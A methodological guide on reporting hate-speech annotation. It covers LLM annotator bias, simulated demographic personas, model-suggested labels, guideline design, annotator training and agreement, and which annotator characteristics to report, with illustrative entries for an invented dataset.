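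The models' strictness also varied with the targeted group. That makes it harder to correct for than uniform strictness, which a user can partly offset. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 126 combinations of model and group, and in 82 of them the model's threshold for that group differed significantly from its usual one. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions also changed the ratings, significantly for the four least capable models. For one of these, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a more hateful rating fell by almost half.

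Dialect is another source of bias. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 relabel seven datasets and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in standard American English. Telling the models about the dialect made them flag these tweets more often. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why prompt instructions need testing even when they look sensible.

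Using several models may not remove such errors, because the models may share them. But if only one model is used, the labels depend on which one was chosen. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared model-based moderation systems across 125 groups and found systematic differences in their thresholds for hate speech.

### Language models that imitate groups of people

Some teams tell a language model to answer as, for example, a Black woman with a college degree, hoping to predict her judgement without recruiting anyone. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. One of their three tasks was rating how offensive Reddit comments are, for which they had 12,489 ratings from 251 people. They compared the spread of a model's predicted ratings with that of each demographic group's ratings.

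When the prompt didn't specify an identity, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile tended to move the answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. In one example, four women rated a comment on abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which didn't reflect the women's disagreement.

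An earlier experiment found that profiles made little difference. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) gave a small model called Solar the profile of each human annotator and had it redo all 136,000 of their annotations. The study covered 1,950 pairings of an annotator characteristic with a target characteristic, such as young adults judging posts about disabled people. People with the characteristic labelled significantly differently from other people in 900 pairings, compared with 65 for the model's imitations. Where both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the two differences were unrelated.

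Whether an annotator profile in the prompt should change a model's label depends on the project. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) evaluated 17 models on Bangla hate speech, changing only the annotator identity in the prompt, and treated any resulting change of label as bias. That standard is right if the model is supposed to apply one rule, but a model meant to represent different groups has failed if its label never changes. In either kind of project, simulated annotators can be treated as evidence of what a group thinks only if there are real labels from that group to compare them with. A paper should never count simulated annotators in its annotator pool.

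### Model suggestions and model-written posts

A common compromise is to have a model propose labels and people correct them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, a task that wasn't about hate speech but was similarly open to interpretation. Five people labelled each excerpt, either unaided or with suggestions from a model.

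When people worked unaided, a majority of them chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented, but they didn't work any faster. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from four to 19. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same.

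This is a serious problem for any dataset used to test models. It also makes agreement figures less reliable, because annotators who follow the same suggestion agree with each other.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which introduces a dataset of hateful text and images, concludes that hints from a model had a negligible influence on its annotators. The annotators normally saw these hints. When they labelled 500 new items without them, their agreement (kappa) was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with them. But agreement can stay the same while the labels shift, and the hints these annotators had already seen may still have influenced them. A better test would randomly assign annotators to label the same posts with or without hints, and compare how many posts each group marks as hateful.

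Models can also write the posts. For *PersonaHate* (2026), models wrote hate speech in the voices of many invented personas, and several model judges then labelled it. This can supply examples about groups that existing datasets neglect. But the pipeline discards refusals, so the dataset leaves out whatever the models would not write, possibly including the most extreme hate. If related models write and label the posts, they may also share blind spots. People can take part at either stage. The 2025 survey describes CONAN, a dataset for which 111 people from three non-governmental organisations wrote typical examples of the hate speech they encountered. Researchers later extended it with machine-written examples that people checked.

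### What to report about a model annotator

The short list for model annotators from Kunilovskaya and colleagues leaves out dates, refusals and the source of each label. With these added, a paper should report the following for each model that had a part in the labels:

- the exact model and version, and whether its reasoning mode was on
- the full prompt, including the order of the questions and any assigned identity
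- the sampling settings, such as temperature, and how many times the model labelled each post
- the dates of the run, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name
- refusals, invalid answers and failures, and what the team did with those posts
- the results of a comparison with human labels, with errors in each direction and for each targeted group
- the source of every label in the released data: a person, a model, or a person who had seen a model's suggestion

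Qwen3.5 ran out of space before answering on 136 of the TikTok comments, and Hakimi and colleagues left these out of the training data. They made up only 0.5% of the total, but if the model's reasoning was longest on ambiguous comments, most of the missing ones are hard cases.

A paper that compares a model's labels with human labels should separately report how the human annotators were recruited. "86% agreement with humans" could refer to the authors, six crowdworkers or members of the targeted group, and each would support a different conclusion. These annotators should label the posts without seeing the model's answers.

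Papers should also mention models that only helped choose the posts. In the TikTok study, annotators labelled the comments independently of the models, but one model had picked out the comments about immigration, and GPT-5.2's labels had helped determine which 5,000 of them the annotators would see.

### The recruitment entry for the invented dataset

For the invented dataset of 6,000 posts, a complete entry could read as follows:

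> The team recruited nine annotators through Prolific and three through two community organisations. Applicants had to be adults, fluent in English and resident in the United States, and nine of the 31 did not meet these requirements. The other 22 took a paid test of 40 posts, and the 14 who scored at least 80% began work. Two withdrew in the first week, one of them because of the content, and the team deleted their 310 labels and reassigned the posts. The remaining 12 gave 1,500 labels each between 2 March and 10 April 2026. Annotators earned $15 an hour for all recorded time. Labels took 40 seconds on average, so the 18,000 labels took 200 hours and cost $3,000 before platform fees. The university's ethics board approved the project. Annotators saw sample posts before they gave written consent, which covers the release of their individual labels without names. They worked for at most two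 hours a day and could stop at any time and keep their pay. The team did not use a language model to choose posts or to suggest or supply labels. It asked annotators not to use chatbots but had no way to check.

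## Reporting the annotation guidelines and training

From the recruitment details, readers learn whose judgement the labels record. They also need to know what question those people were answering. The best record is the guidelines exactly as annotators saw them, with screenshots of the labelling screen. A summary isn't enough, because details as small as the order of two questions can change the labels. A full record contains:

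- the definition of hate speech, with its source and date
- whether annotators applied this definition or gave their own opinion
- the exact question and the answer options
- the examples, with the correct label for each and the reason for it
- the rules for hard cases, such as reclaimed slurs, quotation, irony and counterspeech (posts that argue against hatred)
- whatever annotators saw besides the post, such as the conversation around it
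- the language of the guidelines and the name of any translator
- every version, with its dates and changes

### An experiment with three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions affect agreement. They took 200 tweets from a corpus in which three people had labelled each tweet. The original annotators had split two to one on every tweet, with the majority choosing "hateful" for half of the tweets and "not hateful" for the other half. Röttger and colleagues hired 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. The groups labelled the same tweets in the same order.

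| Group | Question | Other instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion, whatever others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Set your feelings aside; link to detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one | 72.5% | 0.15 |

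The control group had a definition, but its members agreed with each other no more than annotators who were giving their opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views.

One other difference between the published prompts is that the prescriptive group's prompt asked people to disregard their feelings, and the control group's did not. That instruction could explain some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.78, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

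An earlier experiment also found that a short definition does little to improve agreement. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) randomly gave 56 people either Twitter's definition of hateful conduct or no definition, and asked them about 20 tweets on the refugee crisis in Europe. Agreement was very low in both groups, with alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 across the questions. But people who had read the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. The definition seems to have shifted their opinions, though with so few participants, the size of the shift is uncertain.

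Longer guidelines aren't always better. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites research in which the guidelines' level of detail changed the labels, but more detail didn't necessarily help. Röttger and colleagues tested only one set of detailed guidelines, and another set might have worked less well.

All three groups labelled the same tweets, and annotators were assigned to groups at random, but someone who saw only the three kappa values might think that the second group was more careful or had easier tweets. The two low values also need different interpretations, because 0.20 in a descriptive project is a finding about people's opinions, while 0.15 in a prescriptive one is a sign that annotators are not applying the rule.

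Readers can tell these cases apart only if the paper says which approach the team took. When Röttger and colleagues classified 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, they had to infer from the prompts that the three most descriptive ones were meant to collect annotators' opinions, because the papers never said so.

### How two definitions label the same post

Even annotators who follow their guidelines perfectly will give different labels if the definitions differ. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, divide a definition into five choices:

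1. which groups can be targets
2. whether dominant groups, such as an ethnic majority, count
3. whether it matters who is speaking
4. how the text must refer to the group, for example through a stereotype or slur
5. what the text might cause, from insult to violence

They show how to turn these choices into guidelines with a set of questions based on Dutch criminal law. One of their example posts reads "I'm not sexist but female comedians just are not funny!" The first question is whether the target is on the law's list of groups, and gender is. The next is whether the text refers to the group explicitly, which it does. Annotators then decide whether it incites violence, hatred or discrimination. If they decide that it only insults the group, they check whether the law covers insults to that group. It does for race, religion, sexuality and disability but not for gender, so they label the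 post "not hate speech".

Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) instead used the United Nations definition for *MexHat*, a dataset of Mexican Spanish video clips. That definition covers pejorative language about people on the basis of their gender, among other characteristics, so an annotator could reasonably label the same remark as hate speech. If the remark were about comedians of a particular race, it could be hate speech under both definitions. Anyone who combined two such datasets would train a classifier on contradictory labels for insults to women, and agreement figures would not show the contradiction.

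The example also shows why the speaker matters. Khurana and colleagues point out that the remark is fairly harmless from someone with few followers but could damage women's careers if it came from the president of a comedians' union. An annotator who knew the president had said it might decide that it incites discrimination. Yet none of the 20 English datasets they reviewed had a definition that specified whether the speaker mattered, and 15 left open whether dominant groups could be targets.

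A team can also fix some of the five choices and leave others to its annotators. In another of Khurana and colleagues' examples, annotators decide for themselves which groups can be victims of hate speech but must follow set criteria for the rest. A paper on such a project should state which approach applies to each choice, since neither "prescriptive" nor "descriptive" describes the whole task.

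If the definition comes from a law or a platform's policy, the paper should reproduce the text and give its date. Platforms revise their rules, so "we followed YouTube's policy" could soon refer to a different document.

### Hard cases, examples and context

Even a good definition of hate speech can leave it unclear how to label some kinds of post. Without a rule for reclaimed slurs, for example, the label may depend on who annotates the post. *Variationist* (2024), which introduces a tool for analysing language data, includes an example based on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The word "gay" was more strongly associated with the hateful label among straight annotators than among others, and a reclaimed racial slur showed a similar pattern by annotators' race. Guidelines might tell annotators to label a slur as not hateful if the post's author appears to belong to the group and expresses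 no contempt. They should also explain what to do if the post contains no clue about its author.

*To Jev or Not?* (2026) gives a short rule for quotation that was written for language models but that people can also use: attacks that the poster quotes, reports or rejects are not hate speech, and annotators should judge endorsement from the whole post, not from a slur alone. When the researchers added the full definition to their prompts, the models' macro-F1 against the labels in existing datasets rose by as much as 23.6 points or fell by as much as 8.3, depending on the model and dataset. The people who labelled those datasets had followed other instructions, so users can't assume that labels follow a particular rule just because it seems sensible.

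Irony needs a similar rule. Someone may imitate a racist to mock him, and annotators need to know whether to judge the literal words or the apparent intention. Counterspeech often repeats the claim it opposes. *PANDA* (2025), a Chinese counterspeech dataset, trained four annotators to treat counterspeech as separate from both hate speech and neutral content. If a dataset has only two labels, the guidelines should specify which one counterspeech gets and how to label it when it attacks another protected group.

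Bhandari recommends giving annotators reference examples of such edge cases. But examples can introduce bias, and he cites a study in which crowdworkers carried over patterns from the examples in their instructions into the dataset. If every hateful example in the guidelines contains a slur, annotators may overlook hatred expressed politely. This is a good reason to publish all the examples along with the definition.

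The context that annotators see can also change their answers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African-American English, but Okpala and Cheng found that similar information made language models flag more of these tweets. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators rated how toxic each post would be to the group it targeted, first without context and then with it. Users of the dataset can therefore choose the ratings that match their own situation. For example, a classifier that will see only single posts is easier to evaluate against labels from people who also saw only single posts.

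In multilingual projects, translating the guidelines can change the rule annotators apply. The nearest equivalent of "offensive" in another language may be milder or stronger, and an English list of slurs will miss local ones. Papers should report which language annotators read the guidelines in and include each version.

### Wording, screen layout and order

The exact question matters even if the definition stays the same. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, decided whether a comment "might be (perceived as) potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative". An annotator who found a comment harmless could still answer "yes" because others might see it as negative. If a paper called the result a toxicity label, readers would expect a much narrower category.

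Some teams ask annotators about the features of a post and work out the final label from the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this gives different results from asking about the rule itself. They used 2,000 online comments, among other material, and collected 20 labels per comment in each condition. Some people judged whether certain features were present, while others read a rule forbidding those features and judged whether the comment broke it. The two tasks are equivalent in principle, but people were more likely to report a forbidden feature than a broken rule. For comments, the share of annotators who found a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant for only 3.5% of comments, so it matters more for the overall rate of reported violations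 than for most single labels.

Screen layout has an effect of similar size. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone got the same definitions, but each person was randomly assigned one of five layouts. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who labeled all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language marked 33.5%, a quarter more. The single screen also produced the fewest offensive-language labels, so people weren't simply choosing one category instead of the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

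The effect on classifiers was less clear. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The five resulting models detected hate speech with similar balanced accuracy (0.68 to 0.70), and they did no better on test data from their own layout than on data from the other layouts. Layout therefore matters more for estimating how common hate speech is than for training a classifier.

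The order of the questions can also affect the labels. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

The order of the posts can also affect how annotators label them. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that annotators' answers in three crowdsourced datasets depended partly on the items just before. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports that annotators rated a tweet as less hateful if they had just seen a more hateful one, and became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. If a team shows posts in the order it collected them, with all the search results for one slur together, milder posts may look harmless beside the extreme ones. Showing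 the posts in a different random order to each annotator spreads these effects across the dataset. Teams can't do this with active learning, where a model keeps choosing the next post to label, so papers should report active learning if they use it.

Model annotators are more sensitive to task design than people are. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, using 12 task designs with identical definitions. The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. In the six designs most comparable with the human experiment, this share had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 across the five layouts shown to people.

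Repeating the same design gave almost the same labels (median kappa 0.91), so a team that checked only for consistency between runs would have missed the design's effect on the labels. Testing a design on people first doesn't help much, because putting the two questions together made people mark fewer tweets as offensive but made models mark more. Papers should therefore also report whether a model annotator labelled posts singly or in batches, and whether the prompt asked for a confidence score.

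### Training and changes to the guidelines

Training usually starts with a pilot round, in which annotators label a small sample and the team reviews their disagreements. In the pilot for *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), a counterspeech dataset, annotators labelled 500 hateful texts. Their main problems were telling stereotypes from misinformation, dehumanising language from harsh criticism, and stereotypes that called for factual evidence from those that didn't. The team then wrote guidelines with decision rules for each category. Beck suggests asking annotators to explain their answers at this stage, while it is still affordable, to check that they understand the categories the same way.

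Many teams also use practice items with known answers. The four student annotators for *ImpliHateVid* (2025), a dataset of hateful videos, labelled 50 videos that experts had already labelled, then went through their mistakes with the researchers. A paper that describes this training should report who decided the correct answers, how many mistakes annotators made, and whether anyone had to repeat the training or leave. The people who set the answers have a lot of influence because annotators learn their interpretation along with the written rule. This is useful in prescriptive annotation, but it defeats the purpose of a descriptive project, where training should cover only how to use the software and what the question means.

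Researchers can also use items with known answers to test annotators during the main round. Tonneau and colleagues added four known positive examples, two of them from existing hate speech datasets, to each batch of tweets. Four items can catch an annotator who has stopped reading, but they are too few to measure how well someone applies the policy.

In calibration meetings, annotators compare their answers and agree on how to treat similar cases in future. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of how online texts portray people and topics, four annotators met with the researchers to discuss difficult examples and refine the definitions. Such meetings can improve guidelines a great deal, but the written version needs to include the decisions so that other people can read the rules the annotators followed.

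If the guidelines change during the main round of annotation, the dataset contains labels made under different rules. The team can relabel the affected posts, or keep the old labels and record which version of the guidelines applied to each. The paper should report which the team did. If the team did neither and the posts were labelled in date order, users might mistake a new rule for a change in how people talk online.

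### Agreement before and after discussion

Suppose three annotators label 100 posts separately and all give the same label to 70 of them. They then discuss the other 30 and settle 25. The paper could truthfully report 95% agreement, but this figure depends partly on how the discussion went. Annotators may change a label because they overlooked something, or because a colleague is more senior or more stubborn. If the only annotator from the targeted group gives way to the other two, agreement rises and the dataset loses the judgement of the person who may have understood the post best.

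The 70% better reflects how consistently people apply the guidelines on their own. Teams should therefore save the labels from before any discussion, calculate agreement from those, and report separately how many labels changed.

Agreement on new posts after a calibration meeting is harder to interpret. The annotators label these posts independently, but they share an understanding that may go beyond the written guidelines, so another team with only the document might agree less. Researchers can check this by giving the final guidelines to someone who attended none of the meetings and comparing that person's labels with the other annotators' labels.

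### The guideline and training entry for the invented dataset

For the invented dataset of 6,000 posts, the entry could read as follows:

> The team used prescriptive annotation, with its own definition: "A post is hateful if it demeans or threatens a group, or calls for its exclusion, because of race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability, or does the same to a person for belonging to such a group." Majority groups count as targets. The question was "Is this post hateful under the guidelines?" and the only options were "Hateful" and "Not hateful". A slur is not hateful if the post suggests that its author belongs to the group and uses the word without contempt. If nothing in the post indicates who the author is, annotators judge the rest of the text. Quotation and counterspeech are not hateful unless the author endorses the attack or attacks another protected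 group. Annotators judge irony by its apparent intention. The guidelines, in English only, include 24 examples with explanations, eight of them hateful posts without slurs. Annotators saw one post per screen, in a different random order for each person, with its date and any post it replied to but no username. They could open the guidelines at any time. Before the main round, the 14 people who had passed the entry test labelled 60 practice posts and received feedback on each. Two authors and a member of one of the community organisations had agreed on the correct answers. The annotators then labelled 100 pilot posts independently (alpha 0.44), discussed their disagreements in a one-hour meeting, and labelled 100 new posts independently (alpha 0.61). None of these practice or pilot posts are in the dataset. After the meeting, the team added the rule on quotation and issued version 1.0 of the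 guidelines. Annotators did not discuss individual posts during the main round. On 16 March 2026, the team issued version 1.1, which added a coded insult that most annotators had not recognised. The team found the insult in 140 posts that already had three labels. The same annotators relabelled these posts and changed 61 of the 420 labels. The released data contains both the old and new labels. Training and relabelling took about 75 paid hours in addition to the 200 hours of labelling. Both full versions of the guidelines and screenshots of the labelling screen accompany the data.

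## Deciding which annotator characteristics to report

Annotators who read the same guidelines still label some posts differently, partly because of who they are and what they believe. A team can't ask them about everything, and some questions are intrusive. A paper should report a characteristic if research has linked it to different labels, or if readers need it to judge whether annotators could understand the posts. By that standard, the case for reporting the usual age, gender and education is fairly weak, and the case for reporting annotators' attitudes and their connection to the targeted group is stronger.

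### Beliefs and politics

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured both annotators' identities and their beliefs, so the two can be compared directly. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. Annotators then answered questions about themselves and about seven attitudes, such as how harmful they considered hate speech.

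Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more conservative annotators (−0.44). Gender mattered much less. Women's average rating was 0.34 standard deviations above men's, and gender accounts for about 3% of the variation between annotators, compared with about a third for racist beliefs. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, and differed only slightly in how offensive they found them (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale).

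A second experiment was closer to an ordinary dataset, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. A pool with many such annotators would tend to miss hatred of Black people and to flag harmless posts in a dialect that many Black people speak.

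However, conservative annotators sometimes mark more hate speech than liberal ones. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, 109 American crowdworkers each labelled 30 tweets for misogyny, in two rounds of 15. In the first round, right-leaning workers marked 42% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers 29%. The left-leaning workers agreed more often with the researchers' own labels (70% against 63%). Workers with high scores for benevolent sexism, a protective but patronising attitude to women, marked more tweets as hate speech (correlation 0.48) and agreed less with the researchers (−0.47).

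*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 43 UK crowdworkers who labelled 1,600 posts. Workers who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to label a post as sexist or misogynistic, while those who favoured social hierarchies or were hostile to feminism were less likely to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarian annotators hold more benevolently sexist views, which would fit the American results.

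The size of these effects is very uncertain. With 43 people divided into several levels on each scale, a few unusual annotators could produce a large difference. The workers with the highest authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate ones, and agreement was barely better than chance (alpha 0.02). But together, the three studies give good reason not to assume that annotators' politics bias a whole dataset in one direction, because the same political leaning can be associated with fewer hateful labels for one target and more for another.

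### Gender, age and education

Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes offensiveness ratings for 1,500 Reddit comments, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. They hired 262 people through Prolific, a sample matching the US population in sex, age and race. Each person rated about 50 comments on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings of women and men differed by only 0.02 points, and education made no significant difference. Non-binary annotators rated comments 0.24 points lower than men did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did.

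Findings on annotator gender are inconsistent, even when the posts are about women. In the American misogyny study, women marked 42% of tweets as hate speech in the first round and men 31%, but the difference was not significant in the second round, where workers also had to choose a type of hate speech. In Jiang and colleagues' data, men were more likely than women to label a post as sexist, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Readers who learn that a pool was 60% women therefore can't tell whether its labels were stricter or more lenient than a balanced pool's would have been.

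### Ethnicity, dialect, language and country

Pei and Jurgens found larger differences by race. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher, White annotators 0.10 points lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 points lower. They also correlated each group's average ratings with older scores for the same comments, and found a correlation of 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They infer from this that the original annotators were probably White. But White people supply most of the ratings in a sample that matches the US population, so their averages contain less random noise and would correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

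Broad racial categories can also hide variation among the annotators they group together. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines 44,813 labels from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and divides annotators into White people and people of colour. It finds that the two groups differ in which kinds of content are associated with higher hate ratings, but warns against treating these differences as stable properties of racial groups.

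Race is a poor substitute for familiarity with a dialect. Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black annotators would, but found no significant difference. A team that labels such posts should ask directly whether annotators speak or regularly read the dialect.

There is less evidence on first language. Chance and colleagues cite research in which classifiers performed differently depending on the first language, age and education of the annotators who labelled their training data. A paper should still report language proficiency, because an annotator who misses an idiom or a coded insult can't judge it.

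Country matters too, as the five-country experiment by Lee and colleagues showed. The American misogyny study describes earlier research in which crowdworkers from 50 countries rated hatefulness. Their ratings varied significantly by country, but varied more from person to person.

### Membership, abuse and activism

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, cite research in which members of some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tended to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic than other annotators did. This does not show that LGBTQ annotators are stricter in general, but it supports asking annotators whether they belong to the groups that the posts target. Members of the same group still often disagree about slurs, as Chance and colleagues' annotators did.

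Activists can be less likely than other people to label posts as hateful. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared feminist and anti-racist activists with crowdworkers on the same 6,909 tweets. The activists labelled about 15% of the tweets as racist, sexist or both, compared with 26% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. For racism alone, the figures were 1.4% and 5.8%. Kappa between the activists' labels and the crowd majority was only 0.34 overall, but 0.70 for tweets on which the crowdworkers were unanimous.

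The activists may have been better at telling hatred from rudeness, or may have used a narrower idea of hate speech. Waseem's comparison can't separate the effect of activism from that of knowledge of the subject, since the activists had both. Waseem also treated them as a single annotator to protect their privacy, so readers can't see how much they differed.

There is less evidence about annotators' experience of abuse. *Who and What?* analyses a corpus of social media comments that records whether annotators had been the target of toxic comments. This experience was related to their ratings only in combination with their opinion of technology's effect on society.

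*ToxiREX* reports how much toxic language each of its 17 annotators had seen and how often each had been its target. Most had never been a target, but one Spanish and one Turkish annotator had extensive experience of being one. The answers also show that such questions are hard to word. One German annotator reported average experience as a target but no experience of viewing toxic language, which is hardly possible if both questions are taken literally. A better question would define abuse and give a period, such as the past year.

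### How groups can differ when individuals are hard to predict

Researchers disagree about whether results like these show that annotator demographics matter a great deal or hardly at all. Much of the dispute comes from confusing group averages with individual behaviour. Assuming that each member of a group behaves like the group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

Suppose 100 members of a targeted group and 100 other people each label a large number of posts. Members mark 34% of posts as hateful on average and the others mark 28%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points within each group. With 200 people, this six-point difference is statistically significant. Yet if you picked one person at random from each group, the member would mark more posts as hateful only about 61% of the time.

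Membership is even less useful for predicting a single label. The best guess is "not hateful" for both groups, which is right for 66% of members' labels and 72% of non-members'. Knowing an annotator's group doesn't change the guess, so overall accuracy is 69% either way. But the difference between the groups still matters for the dataset. With one label for each of 6,000 posts, a pool of members would produce about 2,040 hateful labels and a pool of non-members about 1,680.

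The averages could also hide a strong effect on a few posts. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 posts contain a coded insult, and 80% of members but only 20% of non-members mark these as hateful. If both groups mark about 29% of the remaining posts as hateful, their averages are still 34% and 28%. But for those 600 posts, knowing whether an annotator is a member is enough to predict their label correctly 80% of the time.

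Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how well a model could predict individual annotators' labels, using about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. The model learned each annotator's habits from that person's other labels. They then added groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation to the model, and compared these with random groups of the same sizes. The demographic groups did not improve predictions significantly over the random ones. For women's labels, for example, the F1 score was 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

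This was a demanding test because the model already had labels from each annotator. The comments were also a general sample, not one selected for attacks on the groups in question. Orlikowski and colleagues expect demographics to help more when the content concerns the annotators' own groups.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, removed the first of these limitations. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets, including the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings. For annotators whose other labels it had seen, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but an identification number for each person improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference. Most of the earlier improvement had come from people with a unique combination of characteristics, which means that the model was using the combination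 to recognise individuals. (A unique combination could also help an outsider identify an annotator, which is a reason not to publish more characteristics than necessary.)

A reanalysis in *Who and What?* also casts doubt on the averages. Pei and Jurgens' statistical model accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were but not in how strict the annotators were, so it treated 50 ratings from one strict person as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. When the reanalysis accounted for differences between individuals, none of the demographic effects remained significant. The estimate for Black annotators stayed at about 0.18 or 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, so the true difference could be zero or as large as half a point. A sample of 262 people is too small to settle whether the groups rate comments differently.

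The main analysis in *Who and What?* also takes account of features of the comments. In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but several had an effect in combination. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In a third dataset, with annotators from many countries, the only characteristic with a consistent effect by itself was an attitude, namely how important they considered protecting the vulnerable. The method is designed to discard small or uncertain effects, so some real ones may be missing.

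For the third dataset, the researchers also split the annotators into two groups with similar demographics that had labelled the same comments. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups. A new pool of annotators with the same mix of ages, genders and countries may therefore not produce the same labels.

Other recent results are more favourable to demographics. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looks at posts on which annotators split into opposing camps, and finds that gender and ethnicity consistently help explain the split. Ethnicity did so in all but one of the datasets tested. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, trained classifiers on 1,400 divisions of the Measuring Hate Speech dataset into training and test data. Demographics helped most when people largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. In one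 such case, they raised the classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks hateful comments above others, from 64.7 to 66.0 out of 100. Shuffling the demographics between annotators removed the gain. In less favourable cases, there was no gain.

Demographics are a weak predictor of how an annotator will label a typical post, but they can matter for contested posts, especially those about the annotator's own group. A dataset paper should therefore report the annotator characteristics relevant to its posts, but nobody should use them to guess how an individual annotator judged a post.

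### Which characteristics to report

| Characteristic | When to report it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Always | Also where annotators grew up, if the posts come from another country |
| Language and dialect | Always | Whether they regularly use the language and dialect of the posts |
| Relevant work or activism | Always | What kind, and which groups it concerns |
| Membership of the main targeted groups | Always, if annotators agree | A separate question for each group |
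| Age and gender | Always, as totals for the pool | Annotators' own description |
| Ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, disability | When posts attack people on that basis, or the pool is meant to represent a population | Categories that suit the country |
| Education | When the pool is meant to represent a population | Highest qualification |
| Politics | In descriptive projects, and for politically contested targets | Position on a left–right scale, or a local equivalent |
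| Experience of abuse | When the labels are meant to reflect harm to the people targeted | How often, in a stated period |
| Attitudes towards the targeted group | In large descriptive projects | A short published scale |

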